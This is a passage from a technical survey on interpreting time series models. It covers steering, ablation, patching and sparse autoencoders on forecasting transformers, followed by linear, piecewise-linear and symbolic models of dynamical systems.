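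hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ,

where λ sets the strength. The output began to oscillate. A direction built from rising series produced an upward trend, and a mixture of the two produced a rising oscillation. This worked on Chronos's forecasts with λ near 0.1 and on MOMENT's reconstructions of its input with λ = 1, but only when they changed every position in the sequence. In heart recordings, steering moved normal heartbeats into the abnormal class.

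These experiments show that shifting the hidden states along the direction changes the output. They are weaker evidence that the direction represents periodicity, because it captures every difference between the two groups, and sine waves also differ from lines in variance and number of turning points. A large shift may also produce oscillations through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary data. Later experiments use matched series to test whether a forecast changes by the right amount when a known parameter changes.

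### Removing and restoring parts

Ablation sets the output of one component to zero and measures how much worse the forecast gets. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, applied it to five leading models, four of them on a benchmark of 144,000 series. The first and last layers mattered most, and large parts of the middle turned out to be dispensable:

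| Model | Parts removed | Increase in scaled forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% of attention heads, 2 feed-forward blocks | 6.12% |
| Toto | 29% of attention heads | 3.54% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of attention heads, 6 feed-forward blocks | 4.24% |

An attention head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. It is harder to locate where a model represents a quantity when several layers carry it, because removing it from one layer may leave the forecast unchanged even though the model uses it.

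Some heads had an identifiable function. Bao and colleagues describe attention as a comparison with the past that gives each earlier moment less weight the further its vector is from the current one. A head with a very narrow weighting can pick out one matching moment, and a run of such matches lets the model copy the sequence that followed. In Chronos, removing the 32% of heads with the most diffuse attention left this copying intact, but removing a single sharply focused head could break it. This is evidence of how the model works, but the machine probably works differently. A forecaster that copies could predict a repeating load cycle very well without representing stress at all.

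Ablations need control series, since some components are necessary for every kind of series. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models transfer to time series, removed 476 components one by one. Removing one head raised the loss by 3.40 on periodic series but by only 0.13 on control series, which suggests that the head has a role specific to repetition. Removing a first-layer head together with that layer's feed-forward block did 51% more damage than the sum of the two separate removals, so testing components one at a time can understate their joint effect.

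In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a damaged input, replaces one component's output with its output from a run on the intact input, and measures how much of the forecast recovers. Kim and Kim damaged the input by shuffling 16-step chunks of the series. On the four datasets where their probes showed attention adding almost nothing, restoring attention's output reduced the squared error by at most 0.022. On the other four, it reduced the error by 0.036 to 0.229.

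Both techniques measure what a particular trained network depends on. Kim and Kim found that removing attention from trained PatchTST models raised the average error by 14.4%, while training the same architecture without attention from the start raised it by only 2.0%. Much of the damage from ablation may therefore come from giving later layers values unlike those in training, which resembles the problem of replacing readings with zeros. Erasing a single property from the hidden states is harder still. Kim and Kim had to delete between 33 and 94% of the 128 dimensions, and the effect on the forecast was inconclusive when compared with a random-label control.

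### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering require the researcher to name a concept first, while a sparse autoencoder looks for features without a predefined list. Its main motivation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, but the model tracks three faults: overheating, vibration and low oil. It could assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one fault occurs at a time, the state shows which one it is. If all three occur together, the directions cancel to (0, 0), so the scheme works only for features that rarely coincide.

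The autoencoder rewrites h as a longer list of activations a, most of them zero, and reconstructs h from that list:

a = TopK(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Other versions drop TopK and minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the second term penalises the total activation. In the example, an autoencoder with three features could recover the three fault directions. A feature may not correspond to anything meaningful, so a researcher still has to find out what activates it and whether the forecast depends on it.

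In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features at each of six points in a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos. He tried to label each feature by the property of synthetic series that its activity tracked most closely, and 17.2% received a label. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 features responded to upward shifts in level and only 45 to seasonality. In the encoder's last layer, seasonality was the most common label, with 1,439 features. He then removed features one at a time in 392 tests on electricity-transformer data. Every removal raised the CRPS, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts. The largest increase, 38.61, came from the middle layer, where the median increase was 1.26. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

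The finding that every feature matters is doubtful. In the longest run on the last encoder layer, removing each of 200 features on its own raised the error by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when Mishra removed the same number of features cumulatively, the error stayed flat, going from 3.59 to 3.58. The likely explanation is that each test also replaced h with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which added the same error each time. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) avoids this by comparing the reconstruction without a feature to the full reconstruction.

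A fixed increase in error cannot explain the large differences in the middle layer, where some features clearly have more effect than others. But Mishra's conclusion links the layer's many level-shift labels to the few features whose removal is very damaging, without showing that these are the same features. Cumulatively removing 64 features there also brought the error to 25.32, less than the increase from removing the most damaging feature alone. Part of that feature's effect may come from leaving the later layers with an unfamiliar combination of features.

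### Do forecasters need superposition?

A network with fewer features than dimensions can represent them without overlap, so the main argument for using a sparse autoencoder no longer applies. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested this on one-layer versions of PatchTST, trained separately on eight standard benchmarks at four forecast lengths. The one-layer models' accuracy was close to that of published three-layer models on several benchmarks, but the gaps were larger on two.

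He trained autoencoders on the feed-forward activations with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many features as the layer has units, then ran the forecaster on the reconstructions. Under strong superposition, the largest autoencoder should preserve the forecasts much better than the smallest, but the average difference was 0.214%. Multiplying each of the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by about 0.031 on data scaled to unit variance. The forecaster did use the layer, since setting its activations to zero raised the error in 28 of 32 settings, by 131.4% in the worst case.

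Unused features, another sign he looked for, are less clear-cut. More than half of the large dictionary's features stayed inactive in three of the four traffic settings, but at most 7% did in the other settings. Yıldırım argues that the active features help reconstruct h but have little effect on the forecast.

His evidence suggests only that small forecasters can do well on these benchmarks without detectable superposition in this layer. Chronos was trained on far more varied data, and its features may well show more superposition. Kim and Kim add that a lack of superposition does not rule out features built by nonlinear computation, such as the volatility they found in PatchTST. When using a sparse autoencoder, it makes sense to start with a small dictionary. If one with half as many features as the layer has units preserves the forecast as well as a larger one, thousands of extra features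 may only divide the same information more finely.

An interpretable feature may not come from training. Yıldırım cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders can extract seemingly interpretable features from randomly initialised transformers. Such features can reflect patterns in the input. Running Mishra's labelling procedure on an untrained Chronos would show how many of his 8,462 labelled features depend on what the model learned.

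### Autoencoders shaped for time

Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each position separately, so a feature can switch on and off while the series barely changes. Liu and Xie's TSAE penalises changes in activation between neighbouring segments, most heavily when the raw segments look alike. It also shares some features across all variables and reserves others for particular ones. On three datasets, its reconstructions preserved PatchTST's forecasts best among five autoencoders, with errors 4.3 to 26.4% below the next best. However, only TSAE received extra training to match the forecasts, which gave it an advantage. On one dataset it still used about 231 active features per position, which makes its explanations long. Liu and Xie found that its features did not consistently track physical properties of the signal better than those of the other autoencoders, and they ask for separate evidence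 of what the features mean.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) define each feature by a few variables and up to four bell-shaped windows in time. A feature might describe several hours of shock in which the patient needs drugs to maintain blood pressure. A second network selects the features behind each prediction. They applied the method to five classifiers of intensive-care patients, using more than 70,000 stays from two databases. On four of the five, replacing the inputs that the method ranked highest changed the predictions more than replacing those ranked highest by any competing method. On the fifth, the method scored 0.016 on this test, against 0.071 for the best alternative.

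Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 feature labels, written by a language model, average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Without the labels, the features no longer clearly outperformed ordinary importance scores in written explanations. Removing the time windows and the grouping by organ system had little effect on faithfulness, but it cut the features' agreement with organ systems from 91.9% to 36.9%. Much of the clinical structure therefore comes from the autoencoder's design, and the classifier's computation may not be organised that way.

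Despite its name, *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) encodes the input series, rather than the model's hidden states, into sparse concepts. It then changes one concept, generates a new series and observes the model's output. This works without access to the model's internals, but the concepts describe the data that the model responds to, and the model may contain no matching variable.

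### Past patterns and future values

Several of these features describe change over time, which a feature can do without being a dynamic concept. A level shift, for example, is a change that has already happened, and a model can detect it without predicting what follows.

| What researchers found | What it describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, roughness, spectral entropy | Readings already received, so an instantaneous pattern | Probes (Kim and Kim) |
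| Trend, level shift, variance shift | Change within the observed history | Probes (Pandey and colleagues); labelled sparse features, except for variance shifts (Mishra) |
| The coefficient φ | A parameter of the rule behind the series | Probes (Pandey and colleagues) |
| Added trend or oscillation | The model's output under intervention | Steering (Wiliński and colleagues) |
| Copying an earlier sequence | A step in producing the forecast | Ablation (Bao and colleagues) |
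| Shock, respiratory failure | A patient's condition during a past window | Sparse features (Yeo and colleagues) |

The coefficient φ is closest to the system's own mechanism, but recovering φ = 0.9 with a probe does not show that the forecaster multiplies the last value by 0.9. None of these results shows that the condition for a dynamic concept is met, since that condition concerns the model's value for the next step.

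### By-products of training

De Felice and colleagues, who want concepts built into the model, could accept these findings and still object that any match is a by-product, because training rewarded low error and did not require a variable equal to thermal stress. The next version of the model might store the concept elsewhere, blend it with another quantity or drop it, so the engineer would have to search again after every update.

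A by-product of training can still be dependable. Computing a quantity that helps determine what happens next usually improves a network's forecasts, so training indirectly favours it. Researchers can also check whether results hold across training runs and on new data. Kim and Kim trained their forecasters from three random initializations, and PatchTST's average feed-forward gain of 20.4 points had a spread of only about 1.5. Yeo and colleagues applied features learned on one hospital database to later patients in the other without retraining, and their faithfulness score fell only from 0.149 to 0.130.

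This reply applies only to quantities that help with the task the model was trained on. Thermal stress affects when a machine breaks, but in the running example it has no effect on the machine's next temperature. Encoding stress therefore helps a network predict breakdowns but doesn't help it forecast temperature, so an engineer might search the hidden states of a network trained to forecast temperature and never find stress there.

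## Linear and piecewise-linear models of the dynamics

An engineer who cannot find a representation of stress inside a large forecasting model could instead fit a model small enough to analyse completely. On this view, people understand a model when they can work out from its equations where it will settle, how fast it will get there and whether it will oscillate on the way, even without saying what any of its variables represents. Linear models allow the fullest analysis, and much of the work in this area tries to keep that advantage for nonlinear systems.

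### Reading a linear model

A linear model updates its state by zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ, where A is a matrix. If the state lies along an eigenvector of A, each update multiplies it by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. In the running example, stress follows sₜ₊₁ = 0.9 sₜ during cool hours. The eigenvalue is 0.9, so stress halves in about 6.6 cool hours.

Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, r(cos θ ± i sin θ). The state turns through the angle θ at every step while its size is multiplied by r. With hourly data, θ = 15 degrees and r = 0.95 describe a daily cycle that loses 5% of its amplitude each hour. In continuous time, the rule is dz/dt = Az, with solution z(t) = exp(At) z(0). The real part of each eigenvalue is then a rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part is a frequency.

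Durstewitz and colleagues point out that linear systems cannot produce stable oscillations, several coexisting attractors or chaos. A linear system can oscillate, but a disturbance either permanently changes the size of the oscillation or fades along with the oscillation itself. A heart returns to its usual rhythm after an early beat, so no linear model can describe it fully.

### Adding coordinates until the system is linear

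Some nonlinear systems become linear when described with more variables. The standard example is

dx₁/dt = a x₁, dx₂/dt = b(x₂ − x₁²).

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Now add a third coordinate, y₃ = x₁², and write y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. By the chain rule, dy₃/dt = 2x₁ · a x₁ = 2a y₃, so

dy₁/dt = a y₁, dy₂/dt = b y₂ − b y₃, dy₃/dt = 2a y₃.

This is a linear system with eigenvalues a, b and 2a. Suppose a = −0.1 and b = −1, and the system starts at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The solution for x₂ is 5(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−t)), which rises to about 2.7 at t = 2 and then decays slowly. The fast rise comes from the eigenvalue b = −1 and the slow decay from 2a = −0.2.

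The general idea, which Bernard Koopman proposed in 1931, is to follow functions of the state q instead of q itself. The Koopman operator K turns any function g into its value one step later, (Kg)(q) = g(F(q)). It is linear even if F is not, because the later value of g + h is the later value of g plus the later value of h. However, it acts on infinitely many functions, and a practical method needs a short list of functions whose later values are linear combinations of the functions on the list. In the example, x₁, x₂ and x₁² form such a list, but many systems have none. For dq/dt = q − q³, the equation for qⁿ contains qⁿ⁺², so no finite list of powers is enough, and the modeller has to cut the list off and accept an approximation.

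Dynamic mode decomposition estimates the matrix A from data. It puts the observations x₁, …, x_T₋₁ in the columns of a matrix X and x₂, …, x_T in the columns of X′, then finds the A that minimises ‖X′ − AX‖². Each eigenvector of A is a pattern across the variables, called a mode, that grows, fades or oscillates at a single rate. Extended dynamic mode decomposition first replaces each observation with functions of its variables, such as products and squares. Deep Koopman methods train a neural network to choose these functions.

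### Coordinates without names

Functions learned by a network come without an interpretation. If y follows dy/dt = Ay, then z = Ty follows dz/dt = TAT⁻¹z for any invertible matrix T. The two systems have the same eigenvalues and give the same forecasts once z is converted back to y, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. In the example, the network could return any invertible linear mixture of the three coordinates.

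The user can undo the mixing by using the eigenvectors as axes, which fixes each coordinate up to its scale when the eigenvalues differ. In the example this gives x₁, x₁² and x₂ − 1.25x₁². But the last is not the expert's original x₂, and only someone who already knew the equations would recognise it. A mode with a 24-hour period is easier to name than one that fades by a tenth each hour, which could be thermal stress or something else in the machine that fades at the same rate.

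### Switching between linear rules

A switching linear model has several linear rules and applies one at each time step. A hidden label k selects the rule zₜ₊₁ = A_k zₜ + b_k, and the model learns both the rules and when to switch between them. For a machine, the labels might correspond to warming up, running and cooling down. A person can inspect the eigenvalues of each A_k and compare the labels with the machine's known phases.

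Abrupt switching fits many real transitions badly. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics*, observe that these models often flicker between labels on real data. Their Gumbel dynamical model replaces the single label with weights wₖ that are positive and add up to 1. It predicts the next observation as

Σₖ wₖ (Sₖ F yₜ₋₁ + bₖ),

where F compresses the previous observation yₜ₋₁ and each Sₖ is one linear rule. Random noise from the Gumbel distribution enters the weights and usually leaves one of them dominant, so the model still has recognisable states but can pass gradually between them.

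Wang and colleagues first tested their model on a simulated racetrack with two straights and two bends. They trained a simple classifier to predict the true states from each model's inferred states, then measured its accuracy on a new run. With sharp transitions, the best switching model scored 96% and theirs scored 88%. With gradual, random transitions, theirs scored 70% and the next best scored 50%. All the models fitted the training observations almost perfectly, with an R² near 0.99, so the fit could not be used to tell which had found the right states. The test with gradual transitions somewhat favored their model, because the simulation drew those transitions from the Gumbel distribution that the model assumes. They list a test with other soft transitions as future work.

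The harder test used recordings of two mice in a cage, with seven tracked points on each animal. An expert had labelled every frame as attack, investigation, mounting or other behaviour. Wang and colleagues fitted a five-state model to 70 recordings without using the labels, then compared its states with the labels on 19 new recordings. They report that it agreed with the labels better than a standard switching model did on all 19. Two of the three dominant states corresponded closely to behaviours the expert had named, and the third captured a pattern with no label of its own. A version with a recurrent neural network predicted the positions more accurately, but its states agreed less well with the expert's labels.

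The states a model identifies also depend on its input. On Formula One data, a model given the cars' positions divided the circuit by location. When given velocities instead, it grouped similar manoeuvres from different places. An expert would prefer the first model if they think about driving in terms of corners, and the second if they think in terms of technique.

### Piecewise-linear recurrent networks

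In a piecewise-linear model, the state itself determines which linear rule applies. The engineer's stress rule has a similar form, since stress only fades below 90 degrees and gains the excess above it. One network that Durstewitz and colleagues favour, the almost-linear recurrent network or AL-RNN, updates its state by

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W Φ(zₜ₋₁) + h.

The function Φ sets the negative values of P chosen variables to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Each chosen variable is either positive or negative, so the state space divides into 2ᴾ regions with one linear rule in each. An analyst can solve for the fixed point of each rule, check that it lies in that rule's region, and determine its stability from the rule's eigenvalues.

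Even one variable is enough for behaviour that no linear model can produce. Take

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + 0.5.

With A = 0.4 and W = −2.4, the state settles into a stable oscillation between −0.28 and 0.39. The rule multiplies small disturbances by 0.4 when the state is negative and by −2 when it is positive, so they shrink by a fifth over each full cycle.

With A = 2 and W = −4, the same formula is chaotic, and each step doubles a small difference between two states. A state that starts at −0.3 moves to −0.1 and then alternates between 0.3 and −0.1. One that starts at −0.299 stays close to it for a few steps, but after nine steps the first is at −0.1 and the second is at 0.412. That gap is about half the system's range, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

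Larger networks can have several long-run behaviours at once. Durstewitz and colleagues trained an AL-RNN on a simulated nerve cell that either stays silent or fires repeatedly, depending on its initial state. The network reproduced both behaviours, and added noise eventually switched both the network and the simulated cell from silence to firing. In another simulation, a slowly changing parameter turned bursts of firing into regular firing. A network trained only on data from before this change predicted it without being given the parameter.

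### What a reconstruction should reproduce

Durstewitz and colleagues want time series models to do more than predict the next values. They defend dynamical systems reconstruction, which fits a model that can replace the original system and, if left to run, should produce the same long-run behaviour. The approach includes Koopman methods, recurrent networks and sparse equation discovery. They argue that for a patient with a long illness, the general course over months matters more than a small change the next day.

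A system's long-run behaviour takes place on its attractors. An attractor is a closed set of states with three properties: a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, trajectories from a surrounding region approach it, and no smaller closed set inside it has the first two properties. It can be a single point, a repeating cycle or the complicated shape that a chaotic system traces without ever repeating.

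The maximum Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories separate:

λ = lim (1/T) log(largest stretching of a small difference over T steps), as T → ∞.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is negative for an attracting point, zero for a stable cycle in continuous time and positive for chaos. In the one-variable chaotic example, each step doubles the difference between two nearby states, so λ = log 2, or about 0.69 per step.

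Chaos makes the usual forecast error misleading. In that example, the states spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 in the long run. A model that has learned the exact rule but starts from a slightly wrong measurement has a mean squared error of 1/6 once its path is no longer correlated with the true one. A constant forecast of zero has an error of only 1/12, so ranking the two by long-range error would favor the constant forecast over the correct rule.

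Reconstruction researchers therefore compare the long-run statistics. For the state-space divergence they divide the state space into boxes and count how often each system visits them. If the true system spends a share pₖ of its time in box k and the model a share qₖ, then

D = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is 0 when the shares agree. For the power-spectrum distance they compute how much of each signal's variation falls at each frequency, scale both spectra f and g to add up to 1, and take

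H = ‖√f − √g‖ / √2,

which runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1. Both numbers depend on choices that the data do not settle, such as the size of the boxes and how much to smooth the spectra.

To learn long-run behaviour, a model must run freely for many steps during training, but in a chaotic system the gradients then grow without limit, because they contain the same product of stretching factors as the Lyapunov exponent. Sparse teacher forcing limits this growth by resetting the model's state at regular intervals to one inferred from the data. The interval is typically about the time a small error takes to double. Durstewitz and colleagues think the training method matters far more than the architecture. *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* puts more weight on model design, arguing that very simple forecasters often match complex ones because they make the step from past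 to future more direct.

### Reconstruction models against forecasters

Durstewitz and colleagues compared reconstruction models with ordinary forecasters on eight real series by letting each model run for 10,000 steps. On each series they trained the AL-RNN, another piecewise-linear network, and a reservoir computer, which is a large random recurrent network with a trained linear output. The ordinary forecasters were PatchTST, the neural network N-BEATS, and AutoARIMA, a classical linear method. They also tested five foundation models without further training. These were DynaMix, which had been trained on simulated dynamical systems by reconstruction methods, and Chronos, Chronos-2, TiRex and Panda. The table gives the lowest state-space divergence in each group.

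| Series | Reconstruction models | Ordinary forecasters | DynaMix | Other foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 0.21 | 3.14 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Road traffic | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Cloud computing requests | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.10 |
| Soil temperature | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| Air pressure | 0.23 | 5.42 | 0.18 | 3.23 |
| Brain imaging (fMRI) | 0.24 | 6.08 | 0.23 | 5.29 |
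| Brain waves (EEG) | 0.22 | 4.86 | 0.18 | 6.79 |
| Airline passengers | 2.78 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 6.55 |

The gap is very large on the air pressure and brain data. AutoARIMA was the best ordinary forecaster on cloud requests, soil temperature and airline passengers, and on two of those it also beat every reconstruction model trained on the series. Both Chronos models beat DynaMix on traffic.

The models rank differently on short-term accuracy. On the fMRI series, AutoARIMA had the lowest short-term error of all the trained models, 2.59 against 4.20 for the best reconstruction model, but its power-spectrum distance was 1.00, the worst possible value. On the EEG series, a piecewise-linear network had the lowest state-space divergence and the lowest short-term error of the trained models, 1.95 against 2.33 for N-BEATS.

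A model can have a good divergence score and still be hard to analyse. The reservoir computer had the lowest divergence of the three reconstruction models on four of the eight series, but it typically needs at least 500 nonlinear units. The piecewise-linear networks have only hundreds or thousands of trainable parameters.

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, introduced DynaMix, a model with about 10,000 parameters trained on only 34 systems. Several AL-RNNs each propose a next state, and another network weights the proposals according to the current state and the recent data. In a test on 54 simulated systems, DynaMix had significantly lower long-run errors than every foundation model they tried, and its ten-step forecasts were about as good as those of the best foundation model. The weights show which AL-RNNs DynaMix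 uses for each system, so a user can compare systems by their dynamics. But because the weights change smoothly with the state, the whole model is no longer piecewise-linear and cannot be analyzed exactly region by region.

They also examined why the other models failed. Many forecast each variable separately, although the variables of a dynamical system influence one another. Training for short-term accuracy lets long forecasts collapse to a constant or a simple cycle. Chronos tends to copy its input, which is called context parroting. The Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection, has a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.87. The exponent was 0.96 for DynaMix's forecasts and 0.02 for those of Chronos, which were nearly periodic.

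Based on such results, Durstewitz and colleagues say they know of no transformer that can reconstruct a dynamical system by these measures. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism of time series foundation models. Hemmer and Durstewitz built DynaMix and also helped write the position paper, so results from other groups are especially important here.

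### Panda

The main candidate for an exception is Panda, a transformer trained only on chaotic systems. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) created its training data by randomly altering the parameters of 129 known systems and coupling them in pairs. They kept the roughly 20,000 new systems that were chaotic. Unlike Chronos, Panda combines information across variables. Adding products of nearby readings to its input, an idea borrowed from extended dynamic mode decomposition, improved its long forecasts.

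Panda's median error over 128 steps on 9,300 held-out systems was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for a version of Chronos trained further on Panda's training data and 0.79 for DynaMix. Its forecasts also kept roughly the right distribution of Lyapunov exponents for up to 3,200 steps, 25 times the length used in training, although it performed poorly on the most chaotic systems.

Its long-run statistics are good at first but become much worse. The table gives the average state-space divergence over different parts of a 3,584-step forecast.

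| Part of the forecast | Panda | Chronos, further trained | DynaMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 steps | 2.82 | 2.52 | 3.06 |
| All 3,584 steps | 4.44 | 3.34 | 3.37 |
| Last 2,048 steps | 15.25 | 7.00 | 3.50 |

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Panda's forecasts eventually drift to the average, as those of most transformers trained on short-term error do. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports the same problem on a food-chain model, where Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could not reproduce the attractor in the long run. Lai and colleagues also warn that their comparison with DynaMix is unfair, because DynaMix needs more input data than they gave it and its training systems all had three variables. Hemmer and Durstewitz's tests gave Panda an advantage over their own model, DynaMix, because Panda's training data included variants of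 the test systems.

The divergence measure is less reliable than it appears in the tables. With another way of estimating it, Panda had the best score over the first 512 steps, at 3.93 against 4.72 for Chronos and 4.75 for DynaMix. A model can also score well by repeating a stretch of its input. Chaotic systems keep passing close to cycles that they never settle into, like the alternation between 0.3 and −0.1 in the one-variable example, so the repeated stretch may visit many of the right states. In the table, the further-trained Chronos matches DynaMix over the full forecast. A copied cycle can be detected from its Lyapunov exponent.

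*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) gives the strongest hint that transformers can do better. The study trained small transformers, each on a single low-dimensional system, and tested them on others. A transfer operator, the counterpart of the Koopman operator for probabilities, maps the current distribution of states to the distribution one step later. The models' internal representations used more dimensions when the attractor had more, even though the input was a single variable, and the study concludes that the transformers infer properties of the attractor from the input. That makes Panda's drift look more like a result of its training than a limit of all transformers, but it doesn't refute the claim by Durstewitz and colleagues, which concerns full reconstruction.

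### Short, noisy and changing series

Critics doubt that the approach matters for most practical series, an objection Durstewitz and colleagues set out themselves. The theory deals mostly with noise-free systems that have up to three variables, a fixed rule and a fully observed state. A sales record reflects thousands of influences, most of them unrecorded, and the rule behind it changes, so knowing that a holiday is coming may help a forecaster more than any reconstruction of past dynamics.

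They reply that noise and outside events can count as pushes on the state, and that their models accept such events as inputs. The fMRI and EEG results support them, since these recordings are noisy and come from a system with far more variables than anyone measures. But they concede that short series of counts or categories are harder, and Hemmer and Durstewitz report severe difficulties with drifting statistics, sudden changes of regime and widely different time scales. For example, on the airline series, which grows over time, AutoARIMA had a short-term error of 1.25, while the three reconstruction models had errors between 5.50 and 9.01.

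The evaluation needs long records too. Durstewitz and colleagues recommend running a model for at least 1,000 steps, and often 10,000, to estimate its long-run statistics. The real series must also be long enough to show how often the system visits each region. A machine that runs for 300 hours and then breaks provides no such record. Wear keeps changing the machine, so it may never settle on an attractor, and the engineer cares most about the moment when its old behaviour ends. Reconstruction might predict that moment, as it did for the simulated nerve cell, but Durstewitz and colleagues say that predicting a regime absent from the data is intractable in general.

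### The levels these models reach

Linear and piecewise-linear models are strongest at describing the rule by which a system changes. An analyst can derive their resting points, cycles and rates of decay from the fitted equations, so they have little structural opacity. The real system may not share these properties, and long-run measures test this only partly, because different rules can produce the same statistics.

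There is less evidence about what the models' states mean. The mouse experiment shows that states found without labels can match what an expert sees in the current frame, which makes them candidates for instantaneous concepts. It did not test whether the model's predicted states match the expert's labels for later frames, as a dynamic concept requires. For thermal stress, a fitted model might contain a coordinate that decays by a tenth each hour and rises whenever the machine is hot. The engineer could then plot it beside her own stress calculation to see whether they agree. This would be much easier than searching the hidden states of Chronos.

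## Finding equations in data: symbolic methods

Symbolic methods search for an equation short enough to write on one line, whereas the piecewise-linear networks above have hundreds or thousands of parameters. An example is x′ = x(1 − x), where x is a population's size as a share of the most its habitat can support, and x′ is its rate of change. A biologist can see from the factor x that the population grows in proportion to its size, and from the factor 1 − x that crowding slows the growth. She can also check the equation against theory and apply it to a population ten times smaller than any she has measured.

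Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, illustrate this last advantage with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses describe the paths planets already follow, while Newton's law also works for a spacecraft on a path no planet has taken. Durstewitz and colleagues add that a forecaster with access to the governing equations could arguably make the best forecasts theoretically possible.

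### Sparse regression on a damped oscillator

Brunton and colleagues' method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), assumes that only a few terms govern the system. Take a weight on a spring with a little friction, where x is the position and v the velocity:

x′ = v, v′ = −x − 0.1v.

SINDy receives only readings of x and v. It first estimates the derivatives from neighbouring readings, for instance as (v(t+Δ) − v(t−Δ)) / 2Δ. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, here 1, x, v, x², xv and v², and SINDy computes each of them at every time step. A least-squares fit then finds the weights with which the six terms best add up to the estimated v′. With slightly noisy data, all six weights will usually differ from zero. SINDy sets every weight below a threshold to zero, refits the terms that remain, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. With a threshold of 0.05,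 the weights for v′ might look like this:

| | 1 | x | v | x² | xv | v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.12 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| After dropping and refitting | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.2 would also have removed the friction term and left v′ = −x, which describes a spring that never stops. The true spring loses about 27% of its amplitude in each full swing. Brunton and colleagues recommend trying several thresholds on held-out data and stopping when adding more terms hardly improves accuracy.

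SINDy's best-known test used simulated data from the chaotic Lorenz system, with a library of 56 polynomial terms for each of three equations. SINDy kept the seven correct terms out of 168 candidates and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03% of the true values.

Estimating derivatives is the weak point. If readings taken every 0.01 seconds have errors of up to 0.001, the error in the derivative can reach 0.1, which is as large as the friction term ever gets while the speed stays below 1. Wider spacing reduces this error but causes another. With about six readings per swing of a frictionless spring, the formula above underestimates every derivative by 16%, so SINDy finds the right terms but a spring that oscillates 16% too slowly. Some later versions, such as WSINDy, avoid differentiation by integrating both sides of the equation over a stretch of time:

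v(b) − v(a) = −∫x dt − 0.1∫v dt.

Integration averages the errors out instead of magnifying them.

A missing variable does more damage. If a camera records only the position x, no equation of the form x′ = f(x) can be correct, because position does not show the direction of motion, as with the photographed pendulum. The user can recover x″ = −x − 0.1x′ by estimating second derivatives, but this magnifies noise even more than estimating first derivatives does.

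### Searching over expressions

SINDy can only choose among terms in its library. *SINDy-PI* (2020) extended the method to equations that contain ratios, which plain SINDy could not identify in the paper's test systems even without noise. On a simulated double pendulum, the extended method found the equations of motion when the noise was low. With more noise, it returned wrong equations that still predicted the motion for a short time.

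Symbolic regression builds the terms itself from variables, numbers and operations. Its most common form, genetic programming, starts with many random expressions and scores each by how well it fits the data. It then changes parts of the better ones, swaps parts between them, and repeats this over many generations. PySR and Operon are widely used implementations. Typically the user gets the best expression at each level of complexity and decides whether the added accuracy justifies the extra terms. Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak (2025) note in *MDBench* that these searches often struggle to converge because there are so many possible expressions. In *LLM-ODE* (2026), a language model guides the changes to the expressions. ODEFormer, a transformer pretrained on simulated systems, skips the search and generates the equations from a single trajectory.

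A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a separate curve for each connection, and its units only add the results, whereas an ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed curve at each unit. After training, the user replaces each curve with a familiar function of the same shape. For the spring, the curve from x to v′ would be a straight line with slope −1, and the curve from v would be a line with slope −0.1. A product needs two layers, because the network has to build it from sums and squares: xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]. The formula is therefore readable only if the network is small and its curves resemble functions that people know.

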